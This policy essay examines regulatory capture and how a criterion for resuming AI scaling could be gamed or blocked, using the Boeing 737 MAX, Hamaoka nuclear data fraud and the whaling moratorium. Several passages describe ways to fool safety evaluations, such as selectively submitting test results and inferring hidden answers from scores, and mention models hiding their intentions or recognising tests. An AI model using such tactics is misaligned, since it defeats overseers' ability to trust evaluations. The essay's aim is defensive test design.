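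Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which leaves the public better off than no regulation would, from strong capture, which leaves it worse off. When the regulator's job is to end a halt, even weak capture can be worse for the public than never lifting the halt. In the earlier example, a safety method has a 30% chance of working and the judge ought to require 90% confidence. If the developer persuades her to accept 50% and designs the test to suit itself, the expected result for the public is 0.3*B* − 0.3 × 9*B*, or −2.4*B*, where *B* is the benefit of a correct pass and 9*B* is the harm of a wrong one. With no halt, developers would scale at 30% confidence, for an expected −6*B*. The capture is therefore weak by Carpenter and Moss's definition, but a halt that nobody could lift would have been worth zero, which is better than either result.

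### Bribes, shared outlook and dependence

Regulatory capture rarely requires bribery. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, think that unspoken bargains, such as those involving a campaign contribution or the prospect of a job, are much more typical in the United States.

Some officials favor industry without being offered anything in return. James Kwak, a contributor to the same book, describes "cultural capture", in which regulators adopt the industry's outlook and sincerely believe that helping it serves the public. On the strict definition, this counts as capture only if companies set out to create that outlook. Many AI researchers in government and industry trained together and share assumptions about which problems are solvable, so they might all be wrong about a safety method even if no capture occurred.

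Dependence on the industry's information is a separate problem. Nolan McCarty shows that in complicated fields, a regulator pursuing the public interest may still reach decisions that favour companies, because only they can supply the necessary knowledge. This may even be the best available arrangement if the alternatives are banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. But replacing a dependent judge with a more upright one would change very little unless she had her own measurements.

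### How companies gain influence

Regulators usually delegate because they are short of staff. They authorise a company's employees to check the company's work, since those employees know the product best. But the company still pays and promotes them, and a regulator that delegates for long enough may lose the skill to notice mistakes.

People also move between regulators and companies. This brings useful knowledge to both, but officials who hope to work for a company have a reason to avoid offending it, and former officials still have contacts at the regulator. Between 2013 and 2017 Southwest Airlines bought 88 used aircraft from abroad and flew them on certificates based on deficient information, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Southwest's senior director of regulatory compliance was a former senior manager at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American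 aviation. An FAA manager who oversaw the airline confirmed that the two had worked together and remained personally close. In October 2019 the head of the FAA's audit office urged the agency to ground the aircraft that still needed inspection, but the FAA gave Southwest several more months. The committee does not prove that the friendship influenced this decision.

Controlling the data lets a company influence even a regulator with no ties to the industry. The company decides what to measure and which results to submit, and the regulator can check the calculations without learning what the company left out.

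Political pressure reaches a regulator through the elected officials above it, and it does not always start with companies. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling, became a standard example of regulatory capture after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Christopher Carrigan found that companies did influence the agency, but that voters and legislators had also pushed it to favor the industry, and that legislators had given it potentially incompatible aims.

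### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots did not recognise the problem and counter it effectively. Boeing had added MCAS so that the MAX would handle like older 737s, which helped airlines avoid expensive retraining.

The FAA had delegated much of the original certification to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* discusses a 2016 survey in which about four in ten of the Boeing employees who answered reported undue pressure. In March of that year, a senior Boeing pilot asked the FAA to remove every reference to MCAS from the flight manual. In November he told a colleague that the system was "running rampant" in the simulator and that he had "basically lied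 to the regulators (unknowingly)". Two months later he reminded an FAA employee of their agreement to delete MCAS from a draft report on pilot training. Senate investigators published the messages. A jury acquitted the pilot of fraud in 2022.

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash. It lifted the ban 20 months later, on condition that Boeing and the airlines made design changes and met new requirements for training and maintenance (WNYC, *Senate Report Faults FAA And Boeing For Failures In Review*). MCAS now had to compare two sensors instead of relying on one, and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly. In January 2020, Boeing dropped its long-held opposition to mandatory simulator training.

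The original design relied on pilots recognising this kind of failure and beginning to correct it within four seconds. In July 2019 the FAA and Boeing tested in a simulator whether two FAA pilots could do this. According to a whistleblower, Boeing staff told the pilots just beforehand to "remember, get right on that pickle switch", meaning the control that counteracts MCAS. One pilot reacted in about four seconds and the other in about sixteen.

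An FAA inspector then ran an informal version on three randomly selected crews in an older type of 737 simulator without MCAS. The crews took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify the fault and between 49 and 62 seconds to correct it, though all three recovered the aircraft. The sample was small, but no crew came close to four seconds.

In December 2020 the committee concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately coached" the test pilots and that Boeing and FAA officials had decided the outcome in advance. A second FAA employee confirmed the account. A government lawyer stopped another employee, whom investigators believed to be the slower pilot, from answering questions. According to The National, the FAA replied that it was confident about the aircraft's safety and that the committee itself acknowledged "a number of unsubstantiated allegations". Boeing said that it took the findings seriously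 and would review them, according to VOA's *Boeing 'Inappropriately Coached' Pilots in 737 MAX Testing, US Senate Report Says*. The committee's Republican staff produced the report, having interviewed only nine of the 21 FAA employees they asked to interview. The report dates the test to July 2019 in one place and to more than a year after the second crash in another. July is almost certainly right, because an inspector mentioned the test in an August 2019 email.

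If the account is accurate, Boeing acted deliberately to get a favourable result, and at least one FAA pilot probably went along with it. It is harder to show that this changed the conditions for return. The redesigned software made a quick reaction less important, and pilots got simulator training after all. The FAA had publicly told Boeing in December 2019 that its schedule was unrealistic, and European regulators did their own review before letting the aircraft fly. Relatives of the victims still asked the FAA to rescind its approval after the Senate report, according to Claims Journal's *Crash Victims Families Want to Rescind Approval for 737 Max* (2020). The conditions were also narrow. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because bolts were missing, a manufacturing fault that the restart review had not covered.

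### Nuclear restarts in Japan

After the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, Japan's parliament set up an independent inquiry, which reported in 2012 that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. The regulators had become captives of the companies, which knew far more than the regulators did. Regulators once decided that operators need not prepare for a long loss of all electrical power, and then asked the operators to write the justification. A long loss of power later disabled the cooling at Fukushima. The main regulator also belonged to the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear energy.

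After the Fukushima accident, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which was more independent and had rules limiting officials' return to ministries that promote nuclear power. In July 2013 the NRA introduced stricter standards on earthquakes, tsunamis, backup power and severe accidents, which each reactor had to meet before restarting. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident and none running fourteen months later. Fifteen have restarted since, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Few other halted industries have had each plant tested so systematically by a regulator created to resist capture.

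Chubu Electric, a power company, applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors at Hamaoka, its only nuclear plant, which stands where a very large earthquake is likely. It had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience. In September 2023 the NRA accepted Chubu's estimate of 1,200 gal (about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity), as The Straits Times reports in *Central Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*.

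Simulated earthquakes vary, so the estimate depends on which simulation the company treats as typical. Chubu told the NRA that it had generated twenty sets of seismic waves and chosen the one closest to their average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that its staff instead picked a wave they liked and then selected nineteen others to make it look average. Nuclear Engineering International reports that they had more than 1,000 data points to choose from, and in some cases nearly 30,000.

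A simplified example shows how much freedom this gives a company. Suppose the simulated waves average 1,000 gal with a standard deviation of 100. About 95% of the time, the average of twenty random waves will be between about 956 and 1,044. But among 1,000 waves, about 100 will be below 872, so a company can choose one at 870 and find nineteen more that average 870. The regulator sees twenty genuine simulations and a representative wave that matches their average. A random sample of twenty would practically never have an average that low.

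The NRA did not detect this in nearly a decade of review. In February 2025 it received a tip through the official whistleblowing system for nuclear safety. The regulator began questioning Chubu in May and kept the inquiry quiet to protect the whistleblower, according to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*. The company admitted the misconduct in December 2025 and announced it on 5 January 2026. NRA member Koshun Yamaoka said that in research it would count as "fabrication or falsification of data", according to Adnkronos' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud*.

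In September, external lawyers reported that at least 208 of the 225 suspect assessments involved improper practices. The falsification had begun by about 2012, and staff had felt pressure from senior management over delays to the restart. Whistleblowers inside Chubu had raised the problem in 2019 and 2021, before the NRA accepted the estimate, but senior managers dismissed them. The NRA also suspected a cover-up because Chubu had overwritten data after its investigation, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026).

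Chubu withdrew both applications, and its president and chairman resigned. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that in November the company asked the chairman, who had been president at the time of the misconduct, to voluntarily return half of six months' pay. That is a small sum compared with what the restart was worth. A delay at Hamaoka would hurt the company's earnings and the government's plan to use more nuclear power, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Fraud Undermines Japan's Nuclear Energy Policy* (2026).

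Chubu intended to mislead the NRA and succeeded for years, so the affair arguably fits the wording of Carpenter and Moss's definition. But the NRA does not seem to have become loyal to Chubu. It suspended the review within weeks of the admission, and its chairman said the screening would be scrapped. Japan had reformed its regulator to end the collusion that the parliamentary inquiry found, but those reforms did little about a company's control of its own data. Hiroshi Yamagata, a safety engineer, suggested in The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026) that misconduct may arise easily with such specialised data when a company's own oversight is weak. Fortunately, the estimate was only one step in a longer review, and the reactors were still off when the truth came out.

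### The same routes in AI

A judge of AI milestones would depend on developers for models, computing power and expertise more heavily than almost any regulator has depended on an industry. Developers already do almost all of the judging themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, each decided when to end their own pauses in 2026. The FAA also delegated work to Boeing, but it could at least take that work back.

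Staff already move between developers and governments. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Geoffrey Irving moved from Google DeepMind to the British equivalent. Governments hire such people because few others know as much, and excluding them would leave whoever judges the milestones more dependent on developers' explanations.

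Control of data is probably the most dangerous route to regulatory capture. A developer could train a thousand test models with planted flaws and send the judge only the twenty on which its tools did best. Every result would be accurate, but the judge would see a selected sample, as regulators did with the twenty simulated seismic waves for the Hamaoka nuclear plant. Political pressure would come from governments that want to stay ahead of a rival or collect the tax revenue.

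The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does little to change this, because it is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could help, depending on who chooses and pays for it, but a company could ignore the auditor without breaking the law.

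Developers have also backed some binding rules. Anthropic endorsed a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Both positions may be sincere, and a careful company has good reason to want its rivals bound by the same rules. In 2024, however, OpenAI opposed a stricter California bill that could have kept dangerous models off the market. Anthropic gave the bill qualified support, and the governor vetoed it.

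A regulator that reassures the public and rarely stops anything could benefit the industry it regulates, as Olney would have recognised. National rules can also displace stricter local ones. Carpenter and Moss describe how federal agencies in the 1990s and early 2000s exempted the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws. In 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws. This doesn't prove capture, because a national law could be stricter than the state laws it replaced. The content of the law, especially whether it could ever keep a developer from scaling, matters more than who supports it.

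### Whether capture is inevitable

Even according to an admiring retrospective in ProMarket, Stigler "overclaims" about regulatory capture. Moss and Carpenter go further and suspect that strong capture is rare, while weak capture may be fairly common. If Stigler were right without qualification, it would hardly matter who judged a criterion for resuming AI scaling.

Closer study has not supported some classic claims of regulatory capture. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the range of broadcast frequencies, and later scholars assumed that established stations had brought this about to keep out competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that the stations had tried. Every major group supported the refusal, including listeners, who wanted to keep costs down and existing broadcasts clear. In mining, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that public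 attention to safety and changes of political leadership affected enforcement in ways that the industry's influence could not explain. In 2024 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) formally rejected a restart at the Tsuruga plant because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor.

This evidence is less reassuring for AI than it looks. Proven cases of capture are scarce partly because Carpenter and Moss set such a high bar for proving it. Most of the agencies in their book are American, and many make repeated decisions about many companies, which gives them a chance to learn and to gain defenders. Whoever decides whether to lift a halt on AI scaling might make only one decision, under pressure from a few very rich companies that all want the same answer.

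Moss and Carpenter list defences that have worked elsewhere, including independent experts, review by courts and officials whose job is to argue the other side. Another defence is to split power between regulators, as European and American authorities did with the MAX. If two regulators each had a 30% chance of giving way to pressure, and they were independent, both would give way only 9% of the time. But a second regulator would offer no protection against carefully chosen data if it received the same data as the first. For example, a second regulator reviewing Chubu's twenty waves alongside the NRA would also have accepted them.

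The Boeing and Hamaoka investigations both depended on people willing to report what they knew. Fifty-seven whistleblowers spoke to the Senate committee, and many FAA employees among them described retaliation. An AI developer's staff might have more to lose if much of their wealth is in shares that would rise sharply once scaling resumed. An engineer who reported a rigged test would then be giving up a large gain as well as risking a job.

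## Pressure to keep a halt in place

Some people would gain from preventing a restart, just as an engineer with shares in a developer gains from one. If they had a say in whether a developer had met a criterion, they could ask for something more each time it did. This pressure leads to false fails, in which the judge keeps a halt in place even though the danger has gone.

A false fail can result from reasonable requests. Suppose a treaty requires tools that find every planted flaw in a test model, and developers build tools that really do make scaling safe. The judge asks them to repeat the result on a larger model, then with flaws planted by an outside team, then in front of a public inquiry. At least the first two requests are justified, because developers can narrow a benchmark. But if each takes two years, the halt lasts six years longer than it should.

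### Who would want a halt to continue

A rival that is behind might use a halt to catch up. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American national security think tank, argues that China knows it trails in AI models and chips, and would gain most by slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up. This assumes that China could cheat. If inspectors could verify the halt in both countries, China would remain in second place and might want to resume as much as anyone. It could still withhold its agreement until it got something in return, as MIRI's draft treaty might allow. Finke sees a similar problem if the halt can end only once a particular state has joined a global AI project. Ending a treaty that has no termination provision generally requires every party's consent, so any party could block a restart.

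A halt would also create jobs for inspectors, treaty officials and safety researchers. Few would lie to keep their jobs, but they might notice remaining problems more readily than solved ones, which would be the funding effect in reverse. Companies selling the best permitted models would face no competition from better ones, and workers whose jobs AI threatened could oppose a restart even if every model were safe. Nobody has measured these pressures in AI. An inspector's salary is a small incentive compared with the billions a developer might gain from resuming.

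Sincere opponents may be harder to satisfy than people with a financial interest, because no test result or payment addresses their objection. Suppose a treaty defines scientific consensus as agreement among 90% of a panel, and 15% of the panel believe that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The panel will never reach 90%, however good the safety research is. Those members may be right, but the panel is supposed to judge whether the research shows that scaling is safe, and their objection doesn't depend on that.

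### What a false fail costs

While a halt continues, the public goes without the benefits of more capable AI. Much of the benefit is only delayed, but someone who dies of a disease that a better model would have helped to cure never receives it. Political support may also fall, since people who accepted a halt until researchers solved a problem will want to know why it continues after the problem is solved.

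Governments that stop believing the halt will end may break it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that the judge is honest and a 30% chance that she will never allow a restart. An honest judge would lift the halt 90% of the time when developers reach the milestone, so the government sees a 63% chance of a restart. If secretly breaking the treaty is worth 40% as much to the government as a legal restart, it will comply, because a 63% chance of a legal restart is worth more.

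Developers then reach the milestone and the judge refuses. The chance that she is honest falls to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 1} \approx 19\%$$

and the chance of a restart next time falls to about 17%. The government now does better by cheating. An honest judge who had found a real fault would lose its trust in the same way, unless she could show the government what the fault was.

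### The whaling moratorium

The best-documented case of a halt outlasting its scientific criterion is probably the ban on commercial whaling. Whalers had hunted several large species close to extinction, and scientists lacked the information to set safe catch limits. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the body through which governments regulate whaling, voted by a three-quarters majority to set all commercial limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The clause, reproduced in the IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, committed the IWC to keep the ban under review, "based upon the best scientific advice", and by 1990 at the latest to assess its effects on whale stocks and "consider modification". It did not commit the IWC to lifting the ban. According to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, members also disagreed from the start about whether whaling was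 acceptable at all.

The commission's scientists spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a new way of calculating catch limits designed to work with poor data. It would forbid hunting any population below 54% of its original size and set quotas that let populations grow above 70%. The scientific committee backed it unanimously, but the commission declined to adopt it at a meeting in Kyoto in May 1993.

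The British scientist Philip Hammond resigned as the committee's chairman. In his letter, quoted in The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, he complained that the committee's unanimous recommendations were "treated with contempt". He told the newspaper that the reasons were political and that adopting the procedure would not have committed anyone to ending the moratorium.

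A year later, the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) accepted that the procedure completed the main scientific part of the work, but barred anyone from using it until members had agreed on inspection, observers and the other parts of a wider scheme. Animal People's *Whales for missiles* (1994) suggested that the moratorium might end in less than a year.

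Negotiations over the scheme lasted until 2006. In 2000 a Japanese delegate, Masayuki Komatsu, accused the United States, Britain and New Zealand of deliberate delay (The Japan Times, *IWC stands by whaling ban*, 2000). In 2001 members were still discussing how many observers to send, how to track ships, whether to keep a DNA record of every whale killed, and who would pay. In 2004 the commission's chairman proposed a package that included national inspectors, international observers and DNA registers, and would have restricted whaling to national waters for perhaps five years. Some governments considered it a good basis for further work, while others rejected it.

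In 2005 Japan proposed a scheme that would have lifted the moratorium. It received 23 votes in favour and 29 against, with five abstentions. Passing it required three-quarters of the votes cast for or against, or 39 of 52, so 14 opponents could have blocked it. The moratorium was hard to lift because of the same three-quarters rule that had made it hard to adopt. By 2007 the commission had recognised that the talks were at an impasse, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental diplomacy.

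Some of the main whaling countries did not wait for the moratorium to be lifted. Iceland left the commission in 1992. Norway, which had formally objected to the moratorium and so was not legally bound by it, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. That year it allowed its whalers to kill 160 minke whales for sale and another 136 for research. Japan kept killing whales under the treaty's research exemption and sold the meat. In 2018 members voted down another Japanese package by 41 votes to 27, with two abstentions, according to IISD, which publishes the bulletin. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, but stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

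The whaling moratorium remains in force. At the 2024 meeting, the sponsors of a resolution on the "orderly development of the whaling industry" withdrew it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024).

### The opponents' answer

Opponents replied that a safe catch limit protects whales only if whalers obey it. If a country is allowed 300 whales and takes 600, it hardly matters how well the 300 was calculated. John Gummer, the British minister responsible, told Parliament after the Kyoto meeting that Britain could not consider ending the moratorium on the basis of the procedure until it was satisfied about inspection and humane killing (Hansard 1993). In 1994 the commission learned that the Soviet Union had substantially under-reported its catches, including many blue, humpback and right whales. False records could also distort the calculation of catch limits, and the commission asked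 its scientists to investigate past catches.

Not everyone accepted the science either. A letter to The Independent, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, objected that nobody outside the committee had yet confirmed the results of its computer simulations. The writer also asked whether Hammond expected a whaling minority to dominate the commission. The question was fair, because scientists can estimate how many whales hunters may safely take but have no special authority on whether anyone should hunt them.

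Inspection was a real obstacle in 1994, but it does not fully explain what followed. One objection to the 2004 package was that it linked agreement on the scheme to lifting the moratorium. A government worried only about cheating would have had no reason to object to that link if the inspections were good enough. In 1993 Gummer had told MPs who wanted a permanent ban that the IWC existed "to manage whaling, not to abolish it". Britain later opposed all whaling except limited aboriginal subsistence hunting, according to the UK Government's policy paper *The International Whaling Commission*. In the Animal Welfare Institute's *2022* (2022), campaigners opposed even reopening inspection talks aimed at resuming whaling.

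The whaling moratorium looks like a false fail to someone who thinks it was meant to prevent overhunting and that good inspection was achievable, but not to someone who thinks killing whales is wrong. The commission never had to say which purpose it was serving, because it could leave the scheme unfinished without declaring the science inadequate. An AI halt could continue in the same way if governments accepted a safety method but never agreed on who should inspect the training runs.

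### Whether a pause on AI could be lifted

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records an informal online discussion with antra, a contributor to Anima Labs, who thinks politics would make lifting a pause "virtually impossible". In antra's view, people who felt threatened by economic change would join the campaign to keep the pause, and competent lobbyists would work for whoever stood to profit most. Rational governments and companies would foresee that a pause would be hard to lift and defect, so antra doubts that controls on training could last more than three or four years.

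Other halts have ended, so "virtually impossible" is too strong. Biologists who stopped some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 soon resumed them under new guidelines. In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause about three years later. The 737 MAX flies again, and fifteen Japanese reactors have restarted. But in March 2011 Germany shut its oldest reactors for a planned three months, and they never reopened. It closed its last reactor in 2023.

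A halt on AI would have much richer opponents than the whaling moratorium did. Whaling was a small industry in a few countries, and most members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) lost almost nothing by voting against whaling. AI developers would also have governments behind them, so a national pause would probably be easier to lift than antra expects. A treaty that gave each rival a veto would be more like the IWC.

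The criterion might also be impossible to meet. If a law requires developers to prove that a model is safe, they have to rule out that it could hide its intentions even under close examination. Trials without a failure, however many, would not show that the failure rate was zero, and a model that recognised it was being tested might pass every trial. Without a breakthrough in understanding what happens inside models, developers might be unable to meet this standard for decades.

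A judge who weighs the two errors doesn't need proof, because the threshold *L*/(*L* + *B*) is always below 100%. But an official who would get public blame for a disaster and no thanks for a timely cure has a reason to ask for proof anyway. As a halt goes on, honest officials also have more reasons to wait, because the likely jump in capability after a restart grows and a method tested on old models becomes weaker evidence about the next ones.

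### Staged incidents

A halt is easy to prolong if scaling can resume after a set period without a serious AI-related incident. Finke warns that someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could deliberately cause incidents. If the rule required two years without a serious incident, a saboteur would need to cause only one every two years to keep the halt in force indefinitely. Existing models would still be in use, so helping a criminal misuse one of them might be enough.

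Finke gives no example of anyone staging misuse, and a developer would instead have an incentive to hide real incidents. But investigators may struggle to tell staged misuse from ordinary misuse, since people already misuse AI models often. The judge can reduce the saboteur's influence by asking what an incident shows about the next generation of models. If a criminal tricks an old chatbot into writing a scam, that is very weak evidence about whether a new training method produces models that obey their operators.

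### When waiting is the riskier choice

The usual reply to complaints about false fails is that a false pass may be irreversible, while a judge can correct a false fail next year. If a false pass does 99 times as much harm as a correct pass does good, and each year of unnecessary delay loses 3% of that good, one false pass is as bad as 3,300 years of delay. On these figures, a judge should tolerate a great many false fails to avoid one false pass.

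This reply assumes that the halt will still be in place next year. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies in several countries would continue to scale slowly under what Axios' *First look* (2026) calls a "verified slowdown". One member of the project who co-wrote the plan puts the chance that such a deal would break down or degrade significantly in its first ten years at about 50%. Another member puts the risk of a secret AI effort overtaking the deal at around 20%. These are forecasters' judgements, with no past AI treaty to check them against, and the 50% includes outcomes short of collapse.

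If the 50% were spread evenly, the risk would be about 6.7% a year. Suppose that all of it meant collapse, and that a race afterwards carried a 40% chance of catastrophe. A judge who is 95% sure that scaling is safe could order another year of tests, which would catch half of the remaining danger. Resuming now carries a 5% risk. Waiting carries

$$0.933 \times 2.5\% + 0.067 \times 40\% \approx 5.0\%$$

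so the extra year gains nothing, even before counting the lost benefits. If the judge were only 80% sure, resuming would carry a 20% risk and waiting about 12%, and she should clearly wait. The risk of breakdown therefore matters most late in a halt, when there is little danger left for tests to find. It matters less if a race would be safer than assumed. At a 20% chance of catastrophe after a collapse, the judge who is 95% sure would cut the total risk to about 3.7% by waiting.

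The reply also fails if nobody can correct the error. Britain's position on whaling hardened during the moratorium, and a false fail that lasts long enough may gain supporters who would never vote to reverse it. A fixed term or a default rule could limit this, though either can be set to favour developers. Some conditions that might be attached to an AI halt, such as limits on unemployment, also concern harms that governments could partly repair later. For those conditions, a false pass is not clearly worse than a false fail, so the judge has much less reason to err on the side of waiting.

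## Writing a criterion that is hard to game

Whoever writes a resumption criterion has to guard against developers who want it to be easy to meet and opponents who want it to be impossible to meet. Medicine, statistics and engineering offer several defences, each of which blocks only some of the ways to reach a wrong answer.

### Fixing the test before the result

Under pre-specification, a developer gives the judge a written plan before running any tests. The plan states which model the developer will test, how many flaws the tool must find, what counts as finding one, and what happens if a run crashes halfway. This prevents the developer from choosing a flattering measure afterwards. The same restriction probably explains part of the fall in successful heart trials once researchers had to register them.

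Companies' own rules often lack numerical thresholds. In August, OpenAI gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm but did not say how much "more evidence of alignment" it wanted before its largest training run (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Hastings-Woodhouse (*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025) found that only xAI's framework specified the benchmarks it would use for dangerous capabilities, and even xAI had not decided which scores would trigger a response.

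OpenAI has since proposed something closer to pre-specification for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders suggest that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The first criterion would concern monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked developers to agree on how much monitoring must improve for each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The proposal still needs figures for these improvements.

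OpenAI would define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stop just short of a threshold and then make its model more capable by teaching it to reason for longer. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, which would close this gap if they had thresholds too. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code.

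The criterion also needs a rule for amendments, because some tests will turn out to be broken. OpenAI writes that its limits can evolve as confidence in safety techniques increases, without saying whose confidence counts. A stricter rule would require anyone proposing a change to publish the reason and disclose any relevant results they have already seen. It would also delay every change until the attempts already registered had finished, whether a judge wanted to tighten the criterion or a developer wanted to loosen it.

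Pre-specifying a test fails if the developer can first try, say, fifty tests in private and then register one that its tool passes. Having the developer register the tool before the judge draws the test prevents this. Suppose there are forty kinds of flaw and the tool handles ten of them well. If the developer picks five kinds for the test, it will pick them from those ten. If the judge draws five at random, the chance that all five are among those ten is about 1 in 2,600.

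### Stronger evidence for earlier stopping

A developer that checks its results five times over 1,000 trials, and stops at the first statistically significant one, has about a 14% chance of finding an effect that isn't there, instead of 5%. Banning early checks would solve this, but it would also delay the acceptance of an excellent method. In 1979 the biostatisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a compromise for clinical trials that allows early checks but requires much stronger evidence to stop at one.

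Suppose the existing tool finds half of all flaws and a developer claims its new tool finds more. The table compares the score an ordinary 5% test would accept with the score O'Brien and Fleming's boundary requires at each check.

| Flaws tested so far | Ordinary 5% test | O'Brien–Fleming boundary | Chance of so large a gap if the new tool is no different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 56.9% | 66.1% | 1 in 200,000 |
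| 400 | 54.9% | 58.1% | 0.13% |
| 600 | 54.0% | 55.4% | 0.8% |
| 800 | 53.5% | 54.0% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 53.1% | 53.2% | 4.1% |

The chance of a false positive across all five checks stays at 5%. In this example, the required lead is the same at every check, about 32 more flaws than the old tool would find on average, so it is much harder to reach after 200 flaws than after 1,000. A developer that waits until the end is barely disadvantaged, because the final threshold rises only from 53.1% to 53.2%.

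The boundary only limits the chance that a tool passes by luck. A tool that finds 53% of flaws is almost certainly better than one that finds 50%, but it is still useless as a safeguard. A resumption criterion should compare the tool with the performance that safety requires, perhaps 99%, rather than with the previous tool.

A developer can also evade the boundary by declaring each version of its tool new, which restarts the count. The judge could respond by dividing a total false-positive rate of 5% across all attempts. The first attempt might get 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and each later one half of the one before, so the total would never exceed 5%. A developer that learned something real from a failure could still try again, but it would have to test more flaws each time. If one developer's pass lifted the halt for everyone, all developers would have to share the 5%. Giving the larger early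 shares to whoever applied first would encourage developers to rush, so equal shares would be safer.

### Secret questions and the Ladder

Developers can train on test questions they have seen, which is the main reason to hide them. But a developer can learn about the answers to hidden questions from scores alone. Suppose the test consists of 1,000 transcripts, and the tool must detect whether the model was lying in each. A developer with no tool submits 100 sets of random answers and learns the exact score of each set. It reverses the answers in every set that scored below half, then takes a majority vote for each transcript. The combined answers will score about 60% on this test, and with 400 sets they would score about 69%. On any other transcripts they would be right about half the time.

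Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm in 2015 to stop this in machine-learning competitions. It announces a new, rounded score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of five percentage points, a random set of answers has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising an announced score of 50%. About nine times out of ten, none of the 100 random sets would raise the score, so the developer would learn nothing it could use.

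Blum and Hardt proved that the best announced score stays close to the true performance even after very many submissions, each of which may depend on earlier replies. However, the guaranteed error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of questions, so cutting it tenfold takes roughly a thousand times as many questions. A judge deciding whether to resume scaling can reveal less than a competition does, because she needs to announce only a pass or a fail. Honest developers would then find it hard to learn from a failure, so she should give them a separate set of practice questions.

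Test questions are difficult to keep secret. OpenAI already held most of the FrontierMath questions and answers when it announced its score. A developer that runs the test on its own computers can record every question the first time, so the judge would have to run the tool on machines she controls and use each question only once. Someone who wrote the questions might also later take a job with a developer. Secrecy stops outsiders from noticing that a test is too easy, though the judge can publish the questions after she retires them. Even if the questions stay secret, a model may recognise that it is being tested.

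### Paying people to refute a result

Every design so far relies on the judge or the developer to notice a fault. A reward for refutation brings in people who gain from finding one. After a developer claims to have met the criterion, a fund pays anyone who can show that the result is wrong. Researchers at the University of Bern run a similar programme called ERROR, which pays reviewers to look for mistakes in published papers and pays more for serious ones. Rewards suit narrowed criteria especially well if the fund also pays anyone who finds a dangerous case that the official test left out.

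The reward for finding a fault has to cover the many searches that find nothing. Suppose a thorough search takes 400 hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour, or $60,000. An expert who thinks there is a one in ten chance of finding a fault would need a reward of at least $600,000 to break even on average. That is large for an academic prize but tiny compared with the $10 billion that a restart might be worth to a developer.

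The same gap creates the main weakness, which is that a developer could offer someone who found a fault $50 million to keep quiet. Rewarding every independent finder over several months, not only the first, would force the developer to buy the silence of people it might not know about. Voiding any contract that forbids reporting a fault would also help.

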